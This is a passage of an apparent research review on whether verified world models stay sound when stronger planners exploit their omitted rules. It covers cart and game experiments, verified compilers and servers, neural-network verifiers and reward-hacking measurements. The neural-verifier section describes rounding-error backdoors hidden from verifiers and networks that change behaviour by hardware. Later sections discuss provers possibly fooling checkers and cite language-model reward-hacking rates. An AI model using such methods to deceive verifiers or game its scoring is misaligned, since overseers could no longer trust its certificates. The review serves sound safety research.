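| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 79% | 9% |

With the wall at position 10, the tester would need about 1,900 runs to reduce the risk of missing it to 1 per cent. With the wall at 8, the blind model passed 66.7 per cent of 300 separate 40-run tests, close to the 66.2 per cent that the formula predicted from a fresh estimate of r.

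Unlike the random runs, the planner hit the wall in all 20 trials at every position, even though r fell more than a hundredfold from the nearest wall to the farthest. Making the error rarer therefore made the test less likely to catch it without making the planner less likely to hit the wall. Aguilar Martín calculates the expected harm as loss × (1 − r)ᴺ, where the loss is the reward lost through the blind model, as a share of what the correct model earns above random pushing. This loss stayed close to 1 at every position, so the expected harm is negligible while the wall is easy to hit by accident and approaches a total loss once the test almost always misses it.

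The blind model is exactly right wherever the cart does not touch the wall. If no test run touched the wall, requiring agreement to nine decimal places instead of two would not reveal the error. Better learning from the same data would not help either, because the blind model and the true one fit the data equally well. Any preference for the true one has to come from the specification or from prior knowledge.

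### Errors that hide and errors that do not

Aguilar Martín tried other errors on the cart, and most were harmless. The test nearly always accepted a model with 3 per cent too much drag, and the planner performed no worse with it. The test never accepted a model with twice the correct drag, though that model would not have made the planner perform worse either.

In a third error, the model left out a smooth patch of extra drag around position 4. Random runs exposed this error 18 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a wall in the same place. With the weaker version of the patch, the error did not reduce the planner's reward. With the stronger version, the planner using the faulty model earned more than the one using the correct model. The planner with the correct model predicted the slowdown near the end of its 40 steps and often took the small reward on the left, while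 the planner with the faulty model continued through the patch. A seeded error can therefore be large and well placed without leading to a bad plan.

Geometry explains why sharp errors hide better than smooth ones. Suppose that the predictions of both the simulator and the model change by at most L for each unit of change in the situation. If the two differ by η at one point, they must differ by more than a tolerance ε at every point within a distance of

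(η − ε) / 2L.

At the cart's own smoothness, L = 1.27, an error as large as the wall's (4.2) would extend at least 1.65 units in every direction, so ordinary runs would be more likely to reach it. This limit doesn't apply to a wall, because the cart's speed drops to zero there in a single step, which no finite L allows.

The same reasoning lets a tester derive a guarantee from a successful test. After 40 random runs, Aguilar Martín could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an error as large as the wall's in a region around the start, provided that L was no more than 5.77. The guarantee was sound, but only 1.9 per cent of the predictions that the exploited planner requested from its model fell in that region.

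Two other simulators gave much the same result. One is a pendulum with a hard stop. Gravity keeps random swings near the bottom, so only 0.07 per cent of random runs reached the stop at its farthest setting. The planner with the blind model ended up against it every time. In the other simulator, a probe moves across a plane with two sticky circular patches, both missing from the blind model. The planner steered towards a large reward behind the patches and got stuck at the edge of one.

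A tester who seeds several errors at once has to measure directly how often a run touches any of them. With the two patches, the chance of missing both is not the product of the separate chances of missing each, because a probe that stays at the near patch never gets to the far one, and a probe that reaches the far patch has usually passed close to the near one.

### World models written by language models

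In these trials Aguilar Martín wrote the blind model by hand. In further trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote the world model as a program from a description of the cart and 40 random runs. When the description mentioned the wall, all 40 programs were exactly right at the first attempt. When it did not, only the runs could reveal the wall, and 20 of 40 independent samples contained no contact with it. Each of those 20 led to a program that omitted the wall, passed the test and sent the cart into the real wall.

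When the sample did contain a contact, the language models usually worked out the rule, writing it exactly in 105 of 111 attempts across the cart and the pendulum. Two of the other six programs contained makeshift patches that fitted only the contacts in the sample, and the test rejected them. The remaining four had the correct stop for the pendulum plus a nonexistent one on the other side. Nobody had seeded that error, and it could matter for safety too, since a planner might rely on the imaginary stop to halt the pendulum.

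The circular patches were much harder. In 156 attempts on samples that contained a contact, no program recovered the shape of the region. The programs often put a straight boundary where the circle should have been. An ordinary least-squares fit found the circle from 12 of 20 samples, so the failures were not always due to insufficient evidence. GPT-5.4 found the circle from none of these samples when told only that the region was a circle, but it worked out the radius every time when also given the centre.

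All these programs were tested on the same runs that the language models had used to write and correct them. Aguilar Martín later scored 1,034 programs on fresh runs. Of the 650 with a perfect score on their own data, 40 failed, and 39 of those failed only where a run touched the omitted wall, stop or patch. A fresh sample helps because an omitted rule now goes undetected only if no run in either set touches it, which has probability (1 − r) raised to the total number of runs. For the wall at position 8, with 40 runs for writing and 40 for testing, that probability is about 40 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the first 40 runs alone.

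Held-out data are clearly better than training data, but the gain is limited because both samples come from random behaviour. Three of the four programs with an imaginary stop also passed on fresh data, and the fourth failed only because its test runs happened to swing far enough to reach the stop.

Some acceptance tests check even less. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program if it runs without breaking any declared condition, such as a stock level never falling below zero. They state that passing this test does not show that the rules are correct. When a small, weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none was correct in every branch.

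### Omitted rules in games

Aguilar Martín's earlier study of board and card games, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how hard it can be to find a rule that rarely comes up in random play but matters in competent play. Six candidate rules for Connect Four and a small chess variant all failed, because anything a planner could force also happened in random play. A corner rule that decided only 3 per cent of random Connect Four games had little effect on competent play, and the rules with a strong effect came up in at least 12 per cent of random games.

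The rule that worked depended on the length of the game. If both generals in the chess variant survive for 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decided 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners, which last longer. By the formula, a test of 40 random games misses such a rule 36 per cent of the time. A planner without the rule scored 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the correct rules, while two planners with the correct rules split their games almost evenly. The faulty model was still right about more than 98 per cent of the positions that came up. The error affects only the end of long games, so it barely changes the average accuracy over positions.

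Examples had repaired the cart model, but they did not repair this one. GPT-5.4 was given up to 54 real positions in which the missing rule applied and 12 rounds of correction, but it never wrote the rule into the program. When the instructions stated the rule in words, its first program was correct.

Another game, Beacon, comes closest to an abstraction that confuses one state with another. Each player has a hidden type, which the opponent can work out from the player's moves, and must guess the opponent's type in the final round. Aguilar Martín's faulty model gets every inference right until that round and then reverses it. Random players reach the final round only about once in 65,000 games, because a wrong move ends the game immediately. In 2,000 random test games, 8,156 checks found no mistake. The planner with the faulty model lost all 1,200 of its games.

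When Aguilar Martín replaced just one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner that used the correct rules, the test rejected the model. A depth-first search found the error after 17 positions. Beacon is unusually easy to search because only one line of play survives, and in most games the number of positions would grow very rapidly. Still, the result supports the proponents' view that testers who sample where a planner is likely to go can catch errors that random testing would almost certainly miss. It is less clear whether this works for a planner stronger than the testers' own, because the testers would then be sampling the wrong places again.

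A test's design can also make it unable to detect an error. In a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, a program written without that rule passed the acceptance test because it predicted the effect of every move correctly. However, it gave the players' view of the board correctly in only 2 per cent of checks. The test compared complete board positions and did not check what a player could see, so testing more games would not have exposed the error.

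### From sampling tests to certificates

These studies do not test guaranteed safe AI as its proponents describe it. No verifier checked the plans, and the models were accepted through random sampling, which the proponents reject as a basis for safety.

Requiring a proof of soundness would have ruled out the blind cart model, because its predictions at the wall don't include the outcome the simulator produces. Experimenters therefore can't delete a rule and then ask for a proof of soundness against the simulator. They have to put the error in the premises of the proof. The error would also be there in practice, because people can prove a model sound only against written laws and measurements, not against the physical world itself.

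For example, the builders might receive a description of the cart that omits the wall, together with 40 random runs. They make a cautious model by widening each prediction by the largest error they see in those runs. If no run touches the wall, the largest error is zero and the cautious model is identical to the one that omits the wall. Aguilar Martín makes the same point about control engineering, where a safety margin fitted to a model's ordinary errors does not cover an omitted mode. A margin of 4.2 everywhere would cover the missing wall, but the verifier could then approve hardly any movement.

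A fair test of the proposal would also need one team to seed the errors and another to audit the model without knowing what they are. The auditors would use every method they have, including proofs, expert review and searches for counterexamples, so the chance that a fault survives would reflect the whole process. For example, an expert reviewing a model of a cart on a track might well notice that it leaves out what is at the end of the track.

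The outcome measure also needs to change, because Aguilar Martín mostly reports lost reward rather than safety violations. The cart data can be roughly translated into violations. If the safety specification forbids collisions, a verifier that relies on the blind model will certify every plan, because no plan in that model leads to a collision. Yet all 20 trials with the blind model ended in a collision, compared with none of the 20 with the correct model.

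These results also come from essentially one planner strength, because the main planner used the same number of candidates and the same horizon throughout. Aguilar Martín did try the cross-entropy method at a single setting, but the same blind models reduced its performance very little because its search rarely reached beyond the wall. The testbed shows that exploitation depends on the planner, but not how it changes as a planner gets stronger.

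### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

Critics and proponents could both dismiss a seeded experiment as artificial. Software engineers have for decades studied a close parallel called *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and checks whether the program's tests detect them. The altered versions are called *mutants*. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) traces the method to the 1970s and describes its two assumptions. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so real mistakes are small. The other is that tests that catch simple faults also catch complicated ones.

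For ordinary software, there is fairly good evidence that mutants can substitute for real bugs. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite research on Java projects and on production code at Google in which tests that caught mutants also tended to catch real bugs. But how well mutants substitute for real bugs depends on the purpose. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study that concluded mutants may be poor substitutes when engineers compare ways of ordering tests. It suggests that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), the standard changes may also produce too many simple errors in arithmetic or logic and too few faults in algorithms and data structures.

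Errors seeded in world models are probably biased toward simple faults in the same way, because altering a friction value or deleting a line is much easier than imitating a team's misunderstanding of how two machines interact. Real faults can also occur in groups, whereas the standard method seeds one at a time.

Ahmed and colleagues compared faults inserted before a neural network's training, in its data or training program, with faults inserted into the finished network. The earlier faults behaved more like real bugs, but they took far longer to create because each one requires a new round of training. In one comparison they cite, the difference was about 150 to 1. An experimenter who wants a learned warehouse model with a realistic fault should therefore remove the rainy days from the training data rather than alter the trained network's weights.

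Mutation testing also has to deal with *equivalent mutants*, which differ from the original program in their text but not in their behaviour. Similarly, some errors seeded in a world model cannot lead to a violation under any plan. Counting these errors as successes for the verifier makes the safety record look better than it is. The experimenters can screen them out by keeping only errors for which a search of the original simulator finds a plan that receives a certificate and still does harm.

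This research doesn't show whether seeded errors are realistic for a planner. A test suite is fixed in advance and either catches a fault or misses it, whereas a planner moves towards faults that raise its predicted score. On the cart, random runs found the missing drag patch and the wall at position 4 about equally often, so a study of tests would have treated them as similar faults. But the drag patch had no effect on the planner's performance or even improved it, while the wall made the planner fail completely. Realistic seeded errors therefore have to make plans look better than they are as often as real errors do, which software research has had no reason to measure.

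Seeding errors can measure how often a planner of a given strength finds an omitted rule of a given rarity, and how often the resulting plan's certificate is false. The rate of false certificates in real use also depends on how many such rules remain in a model that experts have carefully built and audited, which seeding can't measure.

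## Natural errors in systems that were really verified

Critics of guaranteed safe AI worry most about mistakes that careful builders fail to notice. Experimenters can't plant those mistakes, because anyone who thinks of one has already noticed it. A *natural error* is a mistake that remains in a model after the ordinary process of building and checking it.

Seeding can still produce an estimate of how many natural errors remain. Suppose one team seeds 50 errors in a warehouse model, and auditors who don't know where they are find 45 of them, plus 9 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, the auditors have found about 90% of each, so about one natural error remains. But the seeded errors can't show whether natural errors are harder to find, and if the auditors found only a third of the natural errors, 18 remain.

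The alternative is to run strong searchers on systems that people verified in good faith. The errors are then natural, but nobody knows how many there are, so a search that finds nothing could mean either that the model is sound or that the searcher is weak. The closest precedents come from computing, where the model describes a programming language, a processor or a network, and the searcher looks for a program or an input that makes the real system violate a property it was verified to have.

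### A verified compiler

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. The proof depends on models of C and of the processor.

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program has only one correct result, so they could compile it with several compilers and look for disagreements. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

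By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. In the middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster, Csmith found bugs in every other compiler but none in CompCert.

The faults in earlier versions of CompCert were outside the proof or in its premises. Some came from the part that reads C source code, which the developers had not verified. Another came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the lower limit of −32,768 on a number stored in a 16-bit field. The proof therefore succeeded even though CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The certificate was false, but the assembler, a separate program that handles the compiler's output, rejected the instruction before anyone ran the compiled program.

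Regehr, one of the researchers, later wrote that confidence in CompCert requires either checking the formal models of C and the processor or continuing to compare CompCert with other compilers.

These results are good evidence that proofs can remove a whole class of errors that skilled programmers keep making. They are weaker evidence about strong planners, because random programs are a weak form of search. If a million random programs reveal no failure, the failure rate for programs of that kind is below about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound does not apply to a program written to exploit a gap in the processor model. With Aguilar Martín's cart, random runs likewise usually missed a distant wall that the planner hit every time.

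### Verified servers

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems run on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines fail. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results.

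None of the bugs was in the distributed protocols, which the proofs covered, although the researchers spent more than eight months searching them. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In Chapar, for example, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the system used a network protocol that can. The warehouse engineers made the same kind of mistake when they assumed a dry floor.

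A specification can also guarantee less than users expect. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of whether a system may carry out the same request more than once. If the specification allows this, a customer's payment might go through twice and the proof would still hold. Like the robot that parks in front of the fire exit, this is not model exploitation.

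Critics can point out that all 16 bugs survived a process that ended in a machine-checked proof. But the bugs clustered in a small part of the system, and proponents can reply that auditors therefore know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests those boundary assumptions and automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They built it after finding the bugs, so it might catch a smaller share of new ones.

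### Rounding errors in neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers try to prove statements such as "no small change to this image will change the network's answer". Many treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, the numbers a computer can store near 10¹⁶ are two apart, so it gets 0 if it works out 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ before adding the 1.

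Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a searcher can exploit floating-point error in verification. They took ordinary trained networks with no deliberate flaws and looked for images for which the verifier's verdict was very close to changing. For some of these images, the verifier certified that no small change could fool the network, but they then found a small change that did.

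In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed networks to deceive the verifier. They used rounding to hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the network's behaviour, and the verifier failed to detect it. Adding tiny changes to the network's weights defeated this attack, though they expected that others were possible.

A verifier can round outwards so that its range always contains the exact answer, but a deployed network's output can still fall outside that range. The network rounds too, and its result depends on the chip's precision and the order in which it adds numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier the team tested was vulnerable.

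Researchers had argued about this possibility the year before, in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), an essay that proposes projects in verified safety. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, suggested proving that a range containing the actual values never overlaps the unsafe region. Another commenter objected that for a large language model such ranges would grow too wide to prove anything useful, and that an adversary who controlled the order of additions could probably push the model into dangerous behaviour. Omohundro replied by proposing to leave the large network unverified and have it produce a simpler program or controller, together with a proof of safety.

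The attack on ordinary networks matters more for planners than the attacks that use purpose-built ones. A planner that pushes plans to the edge of what the verifier allows will end up in the same borderline region that Jia and Rinard searched, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. A margin wider than any possible rounding error would handle those cases. Networks that detect the hardware they run on are a greater concern if the planner designs the controller and has a reason to deceive the verifier.

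### Hackers against a helicopter

The best evidence for the proponents comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. HACMS aimed to use verified software to protect vehicles from hackers (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

A red team of professional hackers first took control of an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its critical software with formal methods, and the red team could no longer break in, even with the source code and six weeks to try. In a later trial on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, the engineers gave the attackers control of one part of the onboard computer from the start. The attackers could disrupt that part, but the seL4 microkernel, which isolates programs running on the same computer, kept them from reaching the flight controls.

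This was a fairer test than random inputs, because the attackers were skilled and well informed, and the true environment was a real aircraft. But the certificate covered the separation of programs, not whether the helicopter would fly safely. The attackers were also human and had limited time, and nobody measured how the outcome would change as they improved.

The Rowhammer attack exploits the kind of error a better searcher might find. A proof that one program can't alter another's memory assumes that memory cells keep their contents. On many memory chips, however, a program can flip bits in one row by repeatedly accessing the rows next to it, and attackers have used this to discover cryptographic keys. Omohundro cites Rowhammer as a reason to include the electromagnetic and material physics of memory chips in formal models. It is the kind of natural error critics have in mind, because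 a model of memory leaves the effect out and ordinary use of the computer rarely triggers it.

### Proofs written by machines

Until recently, there were few verified systems to attack because the proofs took so much work. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem.

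The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed random data into a library and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements in a project that took a few weeks. Each statement is true if the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, an established proof assistant, checked them.

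The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. This supports the proponents' claim that requiring a proof exposes faults that random testing doesn't, although the faults were in the programs, not in the model behind the proofs.

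The proofs concern compiled machine code, so they don't depend on a compiler or a model of C. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this but warns that much must still be trusted, including the models of the processor and of Linux. The model assumes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time. It leaves out abnormal hardware behaviour and dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code as it starts or runs. Any natural errors are most likely to be in the models of Linux and the processor, where the builders had to describe how an existing system behaves.

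Researchers could run these certified programs on real RISC-V computers under real Linux and give AI systems of increasing strength the same budget to find an input that causes a crash. This test was impractical when verified software was scarce. An input would count only if it met the certificate's conditions. For example, a crash caused by a 70-megabyte input would not make any certificate false.

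Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of programs it couldn't prove safe, and has invited independent verification. The unproved programs could serve as a comparison group. If the searchers crashed many of them but none of the certified programs, it would be hard to blame weak search for the lack of crashes in the certified group. The comparison would be imperfect because the programs Claude failed to prove safe are probably more complicated, and they may also be easier to crash.

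Such a test would be harsher than ordinary planning because the searchers would look for crashes directly, whereas a planner with a task finds an error only if the error makes a plan look better. A high crash rate would therefore not show that planners commonly exploit the model, but a rate of zero against very strong searchers would be encouraging for the proponents.

Another part of the project gives a rough idea of how well a machine-written program matches an existing system. Anthropic's researchers used AI to produce an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how standard Python behaves. When they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and standard Python, the results matched 99.95 per cent of the time, leaving roughly 850 mismatches. OpenNET describes these as known edge cases, so they probably did not surprise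 the builders. But if the builders had not known about them, an acceptance test of 1,000 random programs would have had about a 61 per cent chance of finding none.

#### Can a strong prover fool the checker?

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is a reliable way to control AI because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. This is true of logic, but a proof checker is a program, and even a short one might contain a bug. Keles reports that people discussing new proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, now consider whether a language model could have exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. They commonly validate such proofs with an additional tool called comparator.

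A bug in a checker could produce false certificates that experimenters would mistake for errors in the world model. People can't rule this out by reading the proofs, which can be too long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. An experiment on world models should therefore pass every certificate through at least two independently written checkers.

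The growth in machine-written proofs also changes which natural errors are likely to survive. Reviewers examined seL4 and CompCert closely and other researchers built on them, yet people still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine as closely. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), from the verification company Runtime Verification, describe how an AI formalised some code from a few short prompts and produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. They argue that this did not establish that the code was correct, because that also depends on the specification and the model. A study of hastily specified programs could therefore find many false certificates without showing much about a model that experts had audited for years.

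### The bet on an unpickable lock

Software tests leave out most of what makes the physical world difficult to model. A mechanical lock would be a small physical test, and Goldhaber and Omohundro included a "provably unpickable" one in their list of projects. Designers would simulate the lock and the ways of picking it, then prove that no mechanical picking could open it.

Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubts that sound and useful models of the physical world are feasible. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try to build it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined the bet, but Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds.

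| Deadline | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | There is no formally verified lock design, or the proof does not cover mechanical picking, or fewer than three matching locks exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, and all have failed | Goldhaber wins |
| End of 2027 | Someone has picked it | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | It is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or there were no credible attempts | Each gives half of their stake to an agreed charity |

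Goldhaber questioned the need for three locks, since even a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock nobody can make twice is not practical, and that a bent part could end a picking contest within hours. Goldhaber then agreed to three. The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys that are secure against picking, though nobody has to manufacture them all. The attackers get the design in advance, so that secrecy can't make the lock look stronger than it is. The two suggested an open challenge at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, as one way to attract experts.

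The arbiter is Raemon, a member of the Lightcone Infrastructure team, which runs the forum where they made the bet. Raemon expected to follow the team's majority vote in practice. If Raemon is unavailable, the team will decide or nominate someone else.

They left the definition of picking open. One commenter asked whether using a custom-built device that did something mechanically surprising would count. Another replied that finding a good definition was much of the difficulty of the proof, so a trusted arbiter should judge the one the designers chose. The designers would also have to decide whether trying every key counted as picking. With a thousand possible keys and ten seconds for each, that would take less than three hours. If they decided it wasn't picking, their proof might not satisfy the lock's owner.

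Some attacks work because one mechanism does two jobs. In ordinary locks, the parts that sense the key's shape also check whether the shape is right, so a picker can learn about the correct key by feeling how the parts move. Omohundro would separate the two jobs, so that the part a picker can reach contains no information about the correct key. This might simplify the proof, since the model would have to cover fewer interactions between the lock and a tool. The model would still have to cover wear, manufacturing tolerances and any unusual way of applying force.

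Ignoring a neutral outcome, Goldhaber's side of the bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one in eleven (about 9 per cent). By July 2026, Goldhaber had lowered the estimate to below 10 per cent because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede because AI assistance might still speed up the work. As of early December 2026, no verified lock appears to exist, and less than four weeks remain before the first deadline.

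If nobody produces a certified lock in time, Hatfield-Dodds will win without anyone having attacked one. This would count against the claim that such demonstrations are easy to achieve, but it would be weak evidence that they are impossible, because a lack of funding or interest would lead to the same result. It would provide no evidence about whether stronger searchers break verified models. To test that, attackers of different strengths, such as amateurs, professional locksmiths and AI-assisted teams with custom tools, would each have to spend the same amount of time trying to open the locks.

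### What ARIA planned and what remains

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the most likely source of larger physical demonstrations. ARIA originally described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. Applications under discussion included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

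A separate part of the programme was meant to develop the AI needed for this. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, ARIA planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation after an initial phase in which up to five teams prepared proposals. In an interview, Dalrymple said ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of them, because frontier AI companies now seemed likely to develop many of the required capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA cancelled that part and moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann says the programme also changed direction because international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers had become less likely. It now concentrates on making society more resilient.

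As the tools improve, Ammann hopes to apply them beyond cybersecurity, to embedded devices, energy, transport and medical equipment. One design for such physical systems combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, whose combined behaviour is certified. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

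None of the demonstrations in Ammann's programme thesis sets planners of increasing strength against a fixed, certified model of a physical system. The planned contest between builders of verified defences and a red team with AI tools comes closest. ARIA has experience with such trials, since its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, launched HACMS at DARPA. ARIA could learn much more from the contest by freezing each verified defence and repeating the attack with successively stronger AI models, on equal budgets. If the red team also attacked unverified versions of the same defences, ARIA could tell whether attacks failed because of the proofs or because the red team was weak.

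## Varying the strength of the planner

Experimenters can strengthen a planner in several ways while keeping the world model and the verifier fixed. These changes put different kinds of pressure on the model, so if experimenters made them all at once, they would not know which one raised the rate of false certificates.

### Ways to make a planner stronger

The simplest way to strengthen the planner is to give it more candidates from the same source. If the warehouse robot compares 1,000 randomly drawn routes instead of ten, the routes are no better on average, so any rise in the rate comes from selection alone, as in the best-of-N arithmetic.

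More search iterations also change where the candidate plans come from, because each round builds on the best plans from the previous round. Adding iterations therefore tests how well the model remains accurate on plans very different from those its builders had in mind.

A longer horizon lets the planner reach flaws many steps ahead, such as the rule for the end of long games that Aguilar Martín left out. But it also lets small prediction errors add up over more steps. Experimenters may have to retrain a learned model to predict further ahead, in which case the model is no longer fixed.

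A better algorithm finds better plans with the same number of predictions. Experimenters can compare two algorithms by giving them equal computing time, but they need a separate test of ability to measure how much stronger one is.

Switching to a more capable language model changes more at once than other ways of strengthening the planner, because it adds knowledge that is in neither the world model nor the search method. The model may have learned that rain makes a coated floor slippery, which could lead it to avoid the strip or, given a different goal, to head for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns that exploit rates from different language models do not separate the effect of size from the effects of training, prompting and architecture.

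Comparisons between closely related models are cleaner. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often AI agents earn a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, known as *reward hacking*. It compared DeepSeek-V3 with a variant given further reinforcement learning, or training by reward. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, the exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for the original and 13.9 per cent for the variant.

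The evidence on whether larger models do more reward hacking is mixed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, though the rate was 11.9 per cent for the largest one under the best conditions. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only in models above a certain size. Experiments that use language models as planners should therefore allow for a hacking rate that falls as model size increases or jumps at a certain size.

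### Measuring ability on separate tasks

The measure of a planner's strength must not depend on the experiment's outcome. If experimenters ranked planners by how many deliveries they completed safely in the true environment, a planner that exploited the wet strip would overrun the line, lose points and count as weak. The results would then seem to show that weak planners cause false certificates. Ranking planners by the delivery times that the world model predicts would create the opposite problem, because exploiting an error improves the predicted time and so makes a planner count as strong.

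Testing planners on separate tasks avoids both problems. A search program could plan routes through other halls with an exact copy of the simulator, which has no errors to exploit. For language models, experimenters can use general tests. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the gap between their results on visible and hidden software tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had a gap.

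The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes a more practical scale. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that METR rates each task by how long human testers took to finish it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. The article reports that the horizons of leading models doubled every four months in METR's original results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that capabilities were still rising fast.

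At the original pace, the time horizons of leading models released a year apart would differ by a factor of about eight. That is enough for an experiment, but the estimate for each model is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would hardly affect the growth rate. Experimenters should therefore choose models whose horizons are several doublings apart. They should also add a test of physical planning, because METR's tasks mostly involve software.

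### A search that lost its own solutions

Tian and colleagues measured how a planner can get worse as it searches longer. In the learned world models they used, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the model predicts how that list will change over a block of five actions. A plan consists of five blocks. Its *predicted cost* is the distance between the predicted final list and the list for an image of the goal.

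The planner used the cross-entropy method. In each iteration, it drew 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. After 30 iterations, it returned the average of the 30 sequences kept in the final iteration as its plan. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration, so they could see when the search found a working plan and whether later iterations preserved it.

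In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door from one room to another. When a planner used the world model DINO-WM on 148 of these problems, its success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 iterations and fell to 39 per cent after 30. The predicted cost kept falling, so by that measure the plans were still improving. The success rate fell much less on two other tasks, from 68 to 64 per cent on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80 to 77 per cent on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

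The table gives the success rate of the final plan for three search budgets, with and without a remedy that Tian and colleagues call the *round-trip check*.

| Candidates × iterations | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Wall with check | Cube with check | TwoRoom with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 | 39% | 64% | 77% | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| 900 × 30 | 45% | 59% | 76% | 78% | 78% | 85% |
| 300 × 60 | 28% | 64% | 75% | 65% | 82% | 80% |

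Tripling the number of candidates made no clear difference, but doubling the number of iterations cut success on Wall to 28 per cent. At least on that task, the effect of strengthening the planner depended on how it was done.

Tian and colleagues also found that, on Wall, a planner solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plans failed on 64 of them (52 per cent). This share probably overstates the damage, because plans change from one iteration to the next and some of the 122 successes may have been lucky. The number of problems solved fell by about 25 from its peak to the final iteration.

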